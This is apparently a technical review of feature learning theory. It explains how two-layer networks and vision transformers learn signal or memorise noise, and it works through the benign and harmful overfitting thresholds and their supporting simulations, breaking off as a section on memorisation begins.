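# Signal and noise in feature learning: why neural networks generalise or fail out of distribution

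## The signal-and-noise model of what a network learns

Feature learning theory studies which patterns a neural network learns from its training data, in what order, and how well those patterns work on new data. A modern network has more adjustable weights than training examples, so it can usually get every training example right in more than one way. It can learn a pattern that is really associated with the label, or it can memorise accidental details of each example. Training accuracy is 100% either way, so the difference shows only on new data.

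Since about 2020, theorists have studied the competition between signal and noise in a deliberately simple setting of two-layer networks and artificial data, where every input splits cleanly into a useful part and a useless part. Real images do not split so cleanly, but the simplicity lets theorists use algebra to track each weight through training. Researchers have since used this setting to explain several different failures, including failures on data that differ systematically from the training set.

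### A picture in two patches

Suppose we cut a photograph of a car into small square patches, one showing a headlight and another showing gravel at the roadside. The headlight is good evidence that the photograph shows a car, and headlights will be good evidence in new photographs too. The gravel is not evidence of a car, but that exact arrangement of stones occurs only in this photograph, so a network with enough weights can learn to label the photograph "car" by recognising the stones.

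Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, turned this picture into a mathematical model. In the model, images have many patches, and each class has several features (headlights, wheels, windows for a car), any one of which is enough to recognise it. They call such data "multi-view". The features sit on a few patches, and most other patches hold random noise or faint traces of features from other classes. A forerunner, *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019), added a small, easily memorised patch to images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. Networks that started with a small learning rate memorised the patch at once, and their accuracy on unmodified images suffered.

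Most later work keeps only two patches and one feature:

x = [yμ, ξ]

Here y is the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The vector μ is the **signal**, the part of the input that determines the label. It has d entries and is the same for every example. The vector ξ ~ N(0, σ²I) is **sample noise**. Its d entries are unrelated to the label and are drawn afresh for each example from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses exactly this form. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) places the signal in either patch with equal probability, which makes no difference to a network that treats both patches alike.

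This problem is easy for anyone who knows μ. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with n = 100 training examples, d = 2000, σ = 1 and a signal of length ‖μ‖ = 5. Someone who knew μ could score each input by its inner product with μ (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results). The signal patch would contribute +25 or −25, and the noise patch would contribute a random number with a standard deviation of 5, so the sign of the total would be wrong about three times in ten million.

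But the network has to learn μ, and a completely different solution also fits the same training set. This solution is the sum of the 100 training noise vectors, each divided by its squared length and multiplied by its label. Random vectors in 2000 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the inner product of this sum with any one training noise vector is about +1 or −1, matching the label, give or take 0.22. Practically every training example is therefore classified correctly. For a new example, the inner product averages zero with the same spread of 0.22, so its sign is right only half the time. Cao and colleagues make the general point that once d exceeds n, a classifier built on noise alone can fit the training set perfectly and still guess at random on new data. Fitting an example through its own sample noise in this way is called **noise memorisation**.

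Both solutions are available to the network. Which one it ends up near depends on how training moves the weights.

### One step of training

The network consists of filters, each a vector w of d weights. A filter's response to a patch is the inner product of w with the patch if that number is positive, and zero if it is not. This cut-off is the ReLU function, the most common activation function in neural networks. There are m positive filters and m negative ones, and the output is the average response of the positive filters minus the average response of the negative ones:

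f(x) = F₊(x) − F₋(x), where each F(x) = (1/m) Σ ( ReLU⟨w, yμ⟩ + ReLU⟨w, ξ⟩ ), summed over its m filters

The predicted label is the sign of f(x). The network's second layer does the averaging. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fixes this layer's weights at +1/m and −1/m, so training changes only the filters.

Ordinary training is **empirical risk minimisation** (ERM), which adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the training set as small as possible. The loss on example i is log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))), which is close to zero when the output has the right sign and a large magnitude. Gradient descent lowers the average in small steps, each in the direction of steepest descent.

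Now follow one filter through one step. By the chain rule, each patch of example i contributes a product of factors. One is gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))), which starts near ½ and falls towards zero as the network gets the example right by a wider margin. The ReLU contributes a switch, which is on if the filter's response to the patch is positive and off otherwise. What remains is the derivative of ⟨w, patch⟩ with respect to w, and that is simply the patch. So training moves a filter along the very patches it has responded to:

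w(t+1) = w(t) + (η/nm) · ( Σᵢ gᵢaᵢ · jμ + Σᵢ gᵢbᵢ · jyᵢξᵢ )

Here η is the learning rate, j is +1 for a positive filter and −1 for a negative one, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the switches (1 or 0) for the signal patch and the noise patch. The label drops out of the signal term because it appears there twice, once in the patch yᵢμ and once in the loss, and yᵢ² = 1. Every example whose signal switch is on therefore pushes the filter the same way, along μ. The noise patches push it in different directions, one for each example.

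Nothing else appears in the update. However long training lasts, a filter is its random starting point plus some multiple of μ plus some multiple of each training noise. Cao and colleagues wrote this down explicitly in 2022 and called it the signal-noise decomposition:

w(t) = w(0) + jγ(t) · μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ(t) · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

The **signal coefficient** γ records how far the filter has moved along the signal. The **noise coefficients** ρᵢ, one for each training example, record how far it has moved along that example's noise. All of them start at zero. With the numbers above, 2000 weights per filter have turned into 101 coefficients, and the update rule becomes a rule for the coefficients:

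- γ grows by (η/nm) · ‖μ‖² · Σᵢ gᵢaᵢ
- ρᵢ changes by (η/nm) · ‖ξᵢ‖² · gᵢbᵢ, upwards if the example's label matches the filter's sign j and downwards if it does not

Because of the division by squared lengths, the coefficients are close to the filter's responses to the signal and the noise. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), a study of training under a privacy guarantee, gives these approximations in the same notation as γ ≈ ⟨w, jμ⟩ and ρᵢ ≈ ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩. Cao and colleagues show that training loss is low whether γ is large and ρ small or the reverse, but loss on new data is low in the first case and high in the second.

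The "≈" relies on the vectors being nearly perpendicular. Cao and colleagues make the noise exactly perpendicular to μ. Kou and colleagues drop that assumption and instead require d to be larger than a multiple of n². Huang and colleagues impose a similar condition, but their experiment has n² = 10,000 and d = 2000, so the approximation is rougher there than in the proofs.

The factor gᵢ explains much of the order of events. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate this with a thought experiment in which there are two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the examples show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. The network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training set. gᵢ then shrinks for those examples, and they stop contributing to training. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing feature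 from them, so it memorises them by fitting their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a two-layer network with a smoothed ReLU. In their experiments with ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, single networks averaged 71.66% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a harder relative of CIFAR-10), while the combined vote of ten scored 76.85%. We would expect this improvement if each network learns a different subset of the features. The result is better evidence for the multiple features than for the memorised noise, which the experiment did not measure.

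The decomposition has proved easy to extend. Cao and colleagues needed a modified activation, ReLU raised to a power above two, but a year later Kou and colleagues extended the analysis to plain ReLU. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) tracks four signal directions instead of one, plus the noise terms. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) includes an experiment with a three-layer ReLU network, in which the training method with the lower ratio of noise memorisation to signal learning had higher test accuracy. This experiment is a modest step beyond two layers and uses the same artificial data.

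### The signal-to-noise ratio

The coefficient rules contain the squared lengths ‖μ‖² and ‖ξᵢ‖², so the relative length of the two vectors matters a great deal. The squared length of ξ is a sum of d squares that average σ² each. For large d the total is close to σ²d, and the length is close to σ√d. The **signal-to-noise ratio** is therefore

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

For ‖μ‖ = 5, σ = 1 and d = 2000, this gives 5/44.7, or about 0.11. The noise vector is about nine times as long as the signal.

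The network can still learn the signal because the examples share γ, while each has its own ρᵢ. In the first step of ordinary supervised training, gᵢ is about the same for every example. By the coefficient rules, one example then pushes its own ρᵢ in proportion to ‖ξᵢ‖² = 2000 and pushes γ in proportion to ‖μ‖² = 25. For any given filter, the signal switch is on for about half the examples, so the total push on γ is 50 × 25 = 1250, which is the same order of magnitude as 2000. This is why, in the theorems, the threshold between learning the signal and memorising the noise depends on the number of examples as well as the SNR. Its exact form depends on the activation function.

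SNR measures how strongly the signal affects the weights during training relative to the noise, not how hard the task is. A long noise vector has a large effect even though it is useless for the task. At an SNR of 0.11, a filter that points along μ still makes almost no mistakes.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

Sample noise is only one of the things that researchers call noise, and the others do different damage.

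A **spurious feature** is a real, recurring pattern that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so at test time. The usual example is an image background, such as grass behind cows. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add a spurious feature to the patch model. Their signal patch is the sum of two feature vectors, each of which sometimes has the wrong sign. The **invariant feature** has the wrong sign equally often in every environment (their word for a source of data), while the spurious feature's error rate varies between environments. In one of their set-ups, the invariant feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, while the spurious feature agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The spurious feature therefore predicts the training labels better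 than the invariant one. The decomposition gains a second signal coefficient, and ordinary training increases both signal coefficients.

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term **background feature** for a feature that recurs across examples, as a spurious feature does, but is unrelated to the label even in training. An example is a texture that appears equally often behind cats and dogs. In the paper's model, each background feature has a random strength between 0 and 1 in the training data and between −1 and 0 in the test data, and it carries no information about the label in either.

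Kou and colleagues flip each label with a small probability p and leave the inputs unchanged. In a flipped example the signal disagrees with the label, so the example pushes γ in the wrong direction, and a network that has learned the signal can fit the example only by memorising its sample noise. If few enough labels are flipped, the correctly labelled examples outweigh the flipped ones and γ still grows.

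| Kind of noise | Relation to the label in training | Relation to the label at test | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample noise | None, though each example's noise is unique and can serve as its fingerprint | None | Errors on all new data, including data from the training distribution |
| Spurious feature | Predictive | Weaker, absent or reversed | Good accuracy until the correlation changes |
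| Background feature | None | None, but its typical values change | Good accuracy until those values change |
| Wrong labels | The signal contradicts the label in a share p of examples | The same, if the test labels have the same fault | Pressure to memorise sample noise; error measured against the faulty labels cannot fall below p |

### Why failure out of distribution needs a further argument

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as **out of distribution** (OOD) when the process that generates them, inputs and labels together, differs from the one that generated the training data. The first row of the table concerns error within the training distribution, because Kou and colleagues' theorems draw test examples with the same μ and the same σ as the training set. A network that has memorised noise already does badly on these examples. This is **harmful overfitting**,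 a perfect fit to the training set with test error clearly above the best possible. A perfect fit with near-optimal test error is **benign overfitting**.

OOD error has a component beyond the ordinary gap between training error and test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, includes a separate term for the error added by moving from the training distribution to the deployment distribution. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the worst average loss over a set of distributions on which the model ought to work. They point out that the problem has no solution without assumptions about that set, since no model can generalise to an arbitrary distribution. To explain an OOD failure, then, one has to say what changed between training and test, and why the learned weights are sensitive to that change.

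For spurious and background features, the answer follows from the definition. For sample noise it is less direct, because fresh noise at test time is just as unfamiliar without a shift. Memorisation could still make a shift more harmful, because a network with a small γ and large ρ has little margin to lose if the signal becomes weaker or the noise stronger at test time. Huang and colleagues test this kind of shift by reducing the signal length from 5 in training to 2 at test time while leaving the noise unchanged. Without a comparison on unshifted data, their experiment doesn't show how much of the error comes from the shift and how much was there before.

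### The same decomposition without labels

Many image models learn from unlabelled data by **contrastive learning**. A network called an encoder turns each input into a vector, and learns to give matched inputs similar vectors and unmatched inputs dissimilar ones. A matched pair may be two altered copies of one photograph, or a photograph and its caption. Training is called multi-modal when the pair combines different kinds of data, or modalities.

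The usual loss treats this as a multiple-choice question. Given one input, pick its partner out of a line-up. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced it under the name InfoNCE, with one matched ("positive") sample among N − 1 unmatched ("negative") ones. The version in Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is now standard for images. For a matched pair with encoder outputs u and v, the loss is

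−log ( exp(sim(u, v)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(u, vₖ)/τ) )

where the sum runs over the partner and all the unmatched inputs in the batch, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The number τ is the **temperature**. Dividing by a small τ magnifies differences in similarity, so that a near miss in the line-up costs more. The loss is low when u is much closer to its partner than to anything else.

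This formula doesn't use class labels, so it is not obvious that μ should keep its special place. Huang and colleagues worked out the gradient for a one-layer ReLU encoder on the patch data, with a plain inner product in place of the cosine. Each update is again a sum of μ and the training noises ξᵢ, and the weights decompose into γ and ρᵢ as before, except that filters no longer have a sign j. In supervised training, a filter's noise switch is either on or off. The contrastive update also multiplies the push from a matched pair by the strength of the filter's response to the partner, so stronger responses grow faster and small early leads become large, for both the signal and the noise.

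Huang and colleagues do use labels to choose unmatched examples, taking them only from the opposite class so that the loss can fall close to zero. A system without labels cannot select examples this way.

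## When a supervised network learns the signal and when it memorises noise

For a two-layer ReLU network trained on labelled examples, accuracy on new data depends mainly on the quantity n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d). Kou and colleagues proved in 2023 that such a network fits its training set completely whether this quantity is large or small. Its error rate on new data is close to the lowest possible when the quantity is large, and clearly higher when it is small.

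### The theorem

The data follow the patch model x = [yμ, ξ], and each recorded label is wrong with probability p. The lowest possible error rate against the recorded labels is also p. A network that gets the true label wrong with probability q has an error rate of p + (1 − 2p)q against the recorded labels, because a wrong guess on a flipped example matches the recorded label.

The filters start with random weights of standard deviation σ₀, and every step of gradient descent uses the whole training set. The theorem has several conditions, which involve a large constant C that the proof leaves unspecified:

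- The dimension d is larger than both n² and n‖μ‖²/σ², by a factor of C and some logarithms.
- The squared signal length ‖μ‖² is larger than σ² by a factor of C·log(n/δ), where δ is the probability with which the result may fail.
- The share of flipped labels, p, is at most 1/C.
- The starting scale σ₀ is at most √n/(Cσd), among other limits, and the learning rate is small.
- The number of examples and the number of filters each exceed a multiple of the other's logarithm.

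Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent brings the training loss below any target ε. The number of steps is of order nm/(ηεσ²d), up to logarithms. At that point there are two possible outcomes:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are further unspecified constants. The training loss goes to zero in both cases, and a loss of 1/(4n) is low enough for a perfect fit. The losses on all n examples then add up to at most 0.25, whereas a single misclassified example would have a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. The network has therefore also fitted the wrong labels of the flipped examples.

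The extra error of 0.1 comes from what the network learned, since anyone who knows μ can determine the true label from the test example's signal patch.

### Where the threshold comes from

A rough calculation with the coefficients γ and ρᵢ gives the same threshold.

To fit a training example, the network has to produce an output of order 1 on it. Under the theorem's conditions, most of that output comes from the example's own noise coefficient ρᵢ, so ρᵢ grows to order 1. After that it grows only logarithmically, because gᵢ shrinks exponentially as the output rises.

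How large is γ by then? In each step, one example pushes ρᵢ in proportion to ‖ξᵢ‖² ≈ σ²d, while about half of the n examples push γ in proportion to ‖μ‖². When ρᵢ has reached order 1, γ has therefore reached

γ ~ n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = n·SNR²

Now give the network a new example. The signal patch produces a response of about γ in the right direction. The noise patch produces a random response whose size depends on the length of the filter. The noise part of the filter is a sum of up to n nearly perpendicular vectors, ρᵢξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖², each about 1/(σ√d) long. By Pythagoras, the sum has a length of about √n/(σ√d). The inner product with fresh noise has a standard deviation of σ times that length:

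response to fresh noise ~ √(n/d)

With n = 100 and d = 2000 this is 0.22, the spread of the purely memorising solution in the earlier example.

The network gets the new example right if the signal response is larger than the noise response. Their ratio is

n·SNR² / √(n/d) = √n‖μ‖² / (σ²√d)

and its square is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d). The square appears in the theorem because the response to fresh noise behaves roughly like a normal variable, and the chance that a normal variable exceeds k standard deviations falls off like exp(−k²/2).

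With n = 20 and σ = 1, a signal of length 5 in 100 dimensions gives 20 × 625/100 = 125, which suggests benign overfitting. A signal of length 2 in 1000 dimensions gives 20 × 16/1000 = 0.32, which suggests harmful overfitting. These are only suggestions, because the theorem doesn't say how far above or below 1 the quantity has to be, and neither case meets the theorem's conditions. In the first, d = 100 is smaller than n² = 400, and in the second, d = 1000 is too small once the logarithmic factors are included.

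Because the signal length ‖μ‖ is raised to the fourth power, doubling it has the same effect as collecting 16 times as many examples. Doubling n only compensates for a doubling of d.

### Benign overfitting still involves memorisation

In Kou and colleagues' setting, a network on the benign side of the theorem both learns the signal and memorises the noise. The condition that d is much larger than n‖μ‖²/σ² is equivalent to n·SNR² being much smaller than 1, so γ stays small while the noise coefficients grow to order 1. The network therefore fits its training examples mainly through their noise, whether or not the overfitting is benign.

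Suppose n = 50, d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 8, and ignore the constants. Then γ is about 50 × 64/10,000 = 0.32. On a training example, memorised noise contributes about 1 to the output, three times as much as the signal. On a new example that contribution disappears, and fresh noise contributes only about √(50/10,000) = 0.07 in a random direction, because in 10,000 dimensions a fresh noise vector is almost perpendicular to the noise the network has memorised. The signal contributes four or five times as much as the fresh noise, so the network is nearly always right on new examples despite having memorised noise.

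If the signal is shorter than about (d/n)^¼ = 3.8, the noise in new examples outweighs it. If it is longer than about (d/n)^½ = 14, the theorem no longer applies, because the signal is strong enough to fit the training examples by itself.

In this example, the network looks much worse when judged by test loss than by test error. An output of 0.32 is a low-confidence prediction with the right sign. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−0.32)) ≈ 0.55, not far below the 0.69 for an output of zero, which amounts to a coin toss. Theorems about test loss can therefore put the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting in a different place than theorems about test error do.

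### Two steps in the proof

The rough calculation assumes that γ and ρᵢ keep growing in the same proportion throughout training and that flipped labels don't stop γ from growing. Kou and colleagues devote most of their work to proving these two assumptions.

Plain ReLU helps maintain the proportion because its slope is 1 wherever it is active, so a strong response doesn't grow faster than a weak one. The proportion could still fail if a filter stopped responding to the noise patches of many examples, because their noise coefficients would stop growing while γ continued to grow. Kou and colleagues rule this out by showing that once a filter responds to the noise patch of an example whose label matches the filter's sign, it keeps responding until the end of training. Each step moves the filter along that example's noise vector ξᵢ, which raises its response to ξᵢ by an amount proportional to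 σ²d. Updates from other examples can lower the response, but the inner product of two different noise vectors is only about σ²√d. Even if all n updates lowered the response, their total effect would be about nσ²√d, which is smaller than σ²d when d is larger than n². This is one reason the theorem requires such a large d.

The numbers of active noise patches and active signal patches per filter therefore both stay proportional to n, so the ratio of γ to the sum of the positive noise coefficients stays at order SNR² throughout training. More training doesn't help a network on the harmful side, and the theorem's bounds on test error still hold for a very long time after the network has fitted the data.

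Flipped labels are a more serious threat. A flipped example pushes γ down in proportion to its gᵢ. If the network quickly fitted the correct examples through the signal, their gᵢ would shrink while the flipped examples kept a large gᵢ, and a small minority of wrong labels could undo what the network had learned from the majority. Allen-Zhu and Li's thought experiment relies on this kind of imbalance, in which examples with a learned feature stop contributing to training.

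Kou and colleagues prove that the imbalance stays limited in their setting, because the network fits every example mainly through its own noise. If the network fits example i less well than example k, gᵢ becomes larger than gₖ, so ρᵢ grows faster and the gap narrows. This effect, which they call the automatic balance of coefficient updates, keeps the ratio between any two of the gᵢ below a constant R. The correct examples outweigh the flipped ones as long as p/(1 − p) is less than 1/R, which is why the theorem allows only a small share of flipped labels. Memorisation therefore helps the network learn the signal here, because it keeps the correctly labelled examples involved in training for long enough.

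The lower bound of p + 0.1 needs a separate argument, because it has to rule out a low error by luck. Let G(ξ) be the difference between the responses of the positive and the negative filters to a noise patch ξ. If |G(ξ)| is larger than the signal response, the noise determines the prediction, which is then wrong half the time. Below the threshold, Kou and colleagues find a fixed vector v, no longer than 0.06σ, that changes G a lot when added to the noise. For any ξ, at least one of the four vectors ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v must then make |G| larger than the signal response. Adding such a short vector to normally distributed noise hardly changes its distribution, so each of the four does this with about the same probability, which is at least 0.22. Half of 0.22 is 0.11, which leaves an extra error of 0.1 when p is small.

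### Testing the threshold in simulations

Kou and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with n = 20 training examples, σ = 1 and 10% of labels flipped. The network had 10 filters of each sign. They varied d from 100 to 1100 and ‖μ‖ from 1 to 11, trained each network for 100 steps, and estimated test error on 1000 new examples. The final training loss was below 0.01 in every case. They plotted test error as a heatmap, along with a second version split at an error of 0.2, and they report that the results support the theory.

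The theory predicts that the boundary on such a map follows ‖μ‖ ∝ d^¼, so the signal length that the network needs should rise by a factor of only 1.8 between d = 100 and d = 1100. If n·SNR² were the deciding quantity, it would rise by a factor of 3.3. But the map holds n at 20, so it can't test the dependence on the number of examples.

They also looked more closely at the case with ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100. The test error fell to 0.1, the lowest possible value, while the training loss went to zero. To check the balance between examples, they tracked the margin yᵢf(xᵢ) of each one, and the largest and smallest margins never differed by more than 6. This only weakly supports the proof, because a difference of 6 allows one gᵢ to be about e⁶ ≈ 400 times another, and the proof works only if that ratio is below 9 when 10% of the labels are wrong. In this run n·SNR² is 5, so the signal probably did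 much of the fitting, and the network may not have generalised in the way that the theorem describes.

### A different threshold for powers of ReLU

A year earlier, Cao and colleagues had found a sharp threshold for networks that use ReLU raised to a power q above 2. Up to logarithmic factors, the threshold is at n·SNR^q = 1, where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d).

The formula differs because a power of ReLU gets steeper as the response grows, so strong responses grow faster than weak ones. Let z be a filter's response to the signal or to one example's noise. Early in training, z grows at a rate proportional to s·z^(q−1), where s is ‖μ‖² for the signal and σ²d/n for the noise. Growth of this kind is slow at first and then explosive, and the time it takes is about 1/(s·z₀^(q−2)), where z₀ is the response at the start. Random starting weights give z₀ ≈ σ₀‖μ‖ for the signal and z₀ ≈ σ₀σ√d for the noise, so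 the times are

signal: 1/(σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q)  noise: n/(σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q)

The signal starts growing rapidly before the noise if n‖μ‖^q is larger than (σ√d)^q. Whichever grows rapidly first fits the training set, so all the gᵢ shrink and the other stays close to its starting value. Cao and colleagues prove that the noise coefficients remain tiny on one side of the threshold and γ remains tiny on the other.

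The activation function can therefore change the predicted outcome on the same data. With n = 100, d = 2000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 5, the quantity for plain ReLU is 31, well within the benign regime. For ReLU cubed, n·SNR³ is 0.14, which suggests memorisation. Ignoring constants, plain ReLU needs only a few examples to reach its threshold, while ReLU cubed needs about 700.

This comparison is rough, because the two theorems differ in their assumptions and in what they bound. Cao and colleagues assume no flipped labels, so their network can fit the training set without memorising anything. They also assume a much higher dimension, which grows with the fourth power of n and the eighth power of the number of filters, and they bound the test loss instead of the test error.

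### A task that no linear classifier can solve

In all of these results, one direction μ separates the classes, so a linear classifier would be enough. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, replaced this with an "exclusive or" (XOR) task, where the label depends on whether two perpendicular vectors a and b appear with the same sign. The signal patch is a + b or −a − b in the positive class, and a − b or −a + b in the negative class. Every input is as likely as its negation, which has the same label, so any linear classifier is right exactly half the time. The noise patch and the flipped labels are much as before, except that the noise is perpendicular to a and b.

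A ReLU network can solve the task if its positive filters learn the directions ±(a + b) and its negative filters learn ±(a − b). Meng and colleagues prove that the threshold is again where n‖μ‖⁴ is comparable to σ⁴d, with ‖μ‖ now the length of a ± b. Their conditions on dimension, flipped labels and initialisation are close to those of Kou and colleagues. Judging by the theorem, the harder task doesn't require more data, apart from constant factors.

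The one new condition is on the angle θ between a + b and a − b. If a and b are equally long, the angle is 90 degrees and the two directions don't interfere. If one vector is much longer than the other, a + b and a − b point almost the same way, and learning one class partly undoes learning the other. Each negative-class example then reduces a positive filter's response to a + b by cos θ times the strength of its push on the filter. Meng and colleagues guarantee only that no example pushes more than about twice as hard as another, so their proof works when 2cos θ is less than 1, that is, when θ is above 60 degrees.

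A second theorem covers smaller angles under stronger assumptions. The dimension has to exceed n³m³‖μ‖²/σ², and the starting weights have to be much larger. The theorem guarantees good generalisation only when ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² exceeds m²σ⁴d, and it proves failure only when ‖μ‖⁴ is below mσ⁴d. The outcome between these two conditions is unknown.

The number of examples, n, no longer appears in either condition because the starting weights are larger. Kou and colleagues' limit on σ₀ keeps the random starting weights at most as long as the memorised noise, so they add little to the response to fresh noise. In Meng and colleagues' second theorem, σ₀ is about nm/(σd) and the starting weights are the longest part of the filter, so the response to fresh noise is about nm/√d. Both this response and γ grow in proportion to n, so n cancels in their ratio. More data therefore helps in these theorems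 partly because the initialisation is small.

Meng and colleagues used simulations to test the dependence on n, which Kou and colleagues left out. One set kept d at 200 and varied n from 4 to 598, and another kept n at 80 and varied d from 10 to 406. They plotted test accuracy on axes where a threshold of the form n‖μ‖⁴ = constant × σ⁴d would appear as a straight line, and the contours of equal accuracy were straight. All of these runs used cos θ = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, for which the simple threshold has no proof. Many also had more examples than dimensions. The formula therefore seems to hold well beyond the conditions under which anyone has derived it.

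The timing can also differ on XOR data. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* studies a related task in which each class consists of clusters of points and a constant fraction of the labels are wrong. It proves that a two-layer ReLU network first reaches perfect training accuracy with nearly random test accuracy, then generalises almost optimally later in training. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". It could not happen in Kou and colleagues' setting, where the balance between signal and noise is the same early and late in training.

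### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and weights them using an operation called attention. *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a small version with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each input has one signal patch and several noise patches, one of which is much stronger than the rest. The signal is a vector μ₊ for one class and a perpendicular vector μ₋ of the same length for the other, and no labels are flipped.

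Attention creates a feedback loop. If the network gives slightly more weight to the signal patch, the rest of the network learns more from the signal, which in turn increases the weight on the signal patch. The same loop can amplify noise. Jiang and colleagues prove that the test loss is close to zero if n·SNR² is at least of order 1, and that it stays at a constant level if 1/(n·SNR²) is at least of order 1.

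They point out that when the SNR is below 1, a transformer needs fewer examples than Cao and colleagues' network, because SNR² is then larger than SNR^q. Comparing the transformer with a plain ReLU network is harder. In the example with n = 50, d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = 8, n·SNR² is 0.32, which would count as harmful for a transformer, although the ReLU network classifies new data almost perfectly. But Jiang and colleagues measure test loss, and the ReLU network's test loss is also poor. The condition on n·SNR² concerns whether the network is confident on new data, while Kou and colleagues' condition concerns whether it is right, so the formulas don't show that ReLU networks learn from less data than transformers do.

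Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended this analysis to training against deliberate attacks. Before each step, the training procedure alters every patch by a vector of length up to τ, chosen to increase the loss as much as possible, and the network then learns from the altered examples. "Robust" test error counts a new example as wrong if any alteration within this limit would make the network misclassify it. The results depend on how τ compares with the length of the signal:

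| Size of the attack | What the network does | Sufficient condition for small error |
|---|---|---|
| τ up to order ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer | Attention learns almost as it does without attacks | n·SNR² at least of order 1 |
| τ larger than that, up to order ‖μ‖ | Attention stays nearly uniform and the network behaves like a linear model | n·SNR² at least of order 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss |
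| τ at least ‖μ‖ | An attacker can erase the signal | None: every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.25 |

In the first two cases, the ordinary test error is at most exp(−c·d·SNR²) for some constant c. Since d·SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ², once the condition in the table holds, this bound depends only on the length of the signal relative to σ, not on the number of examples. The robust error has a similar bound, with an extra factor of (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² in the exponent, which has the same effect as shortening the signal by τ.

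Jiang and colleagues prove that the network fails when n·SNR² is small, whereas Zhang, Ding and colleagues support this with heatmaps rather than a proof. On artificial data with d = 1024, 16 patches and between 2 and 22 training examples, they found that a curve of constant n·SNR² clearly separated high accuracy from low. They report the same pattern on real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and with a standard full-size vision transformer.

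These experiments are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The artificial-data experiments stop training at a loss of 0.01 and use an attention layer of width 128. At that loss, the theorem requires a width of at least n²/ε², which is 40,000 for two examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The real-image experiments scale every picture to the same length and add Gaussian noise to control the SNR. This tests the formula on realistic signals, but the noise is still the kind the theory assumes, which has far less structure than the irrelevant content of an ordinary photograph.

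### The need for high dimension

Every threshold theorem described here assumes that the data have many more dimensions than there are training examples. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks makes this assumption, though data of fixed dimension are often more realistic. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the requirement that d exceed n² would allow only about 55 training images, but the training set has 50,000.

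In the proofs, high dimension lets the network fit each example's noise without disturbing the others, and it makes fresh noise nearly perpendicular to whatever the network has memorised. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) shows another way to keep memorised noise from affecting most new predictions. Its inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, with no separate signal and noise patches. Some neurons start with ordinary random weights and learn a smooth approximation to the overall pattern. Others start out active only on tiny caps of the sphere, and they add a narrow spike at each training point to correct the remaining error. The caps shrink as the training set grows, so a new input rarely lands on a spike, and the test error approaches the best possible value. The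 proof depends on an initialisation designed to produce the spikes, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find this solution from a standard starting point.

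## Three tests of the claim that memorised noise causes failure

A network that overfits harmfully has memorised noise and also responds too weakly to the signal. The threshold theorems don't show which fault causes the failure, and a network on the benign side of the threshold memorises about as much noise but still classifies new data well. To test whether memorisation causes the failure, researchers have removed the examples that networks memorise, changed training so that networks memorise less, and split trained networks into a part that follows the rule and a part that stores exceptions.

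### Removing the examples that networks memorise

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea that memorisation helps when data is **long-tailed**, meaning that rare and atypical examples together make up a large share of it. A training set might contain hundreds of ordinary photographs of bees and only one of a bee seen from below. A network that memorises that one is more likely to classify a similar test photograph correctly. During training, though, the network can't distinguish a rare but correctly labelled image from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both.

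Their measure of memorisation compares networks that have and have not seen an example:

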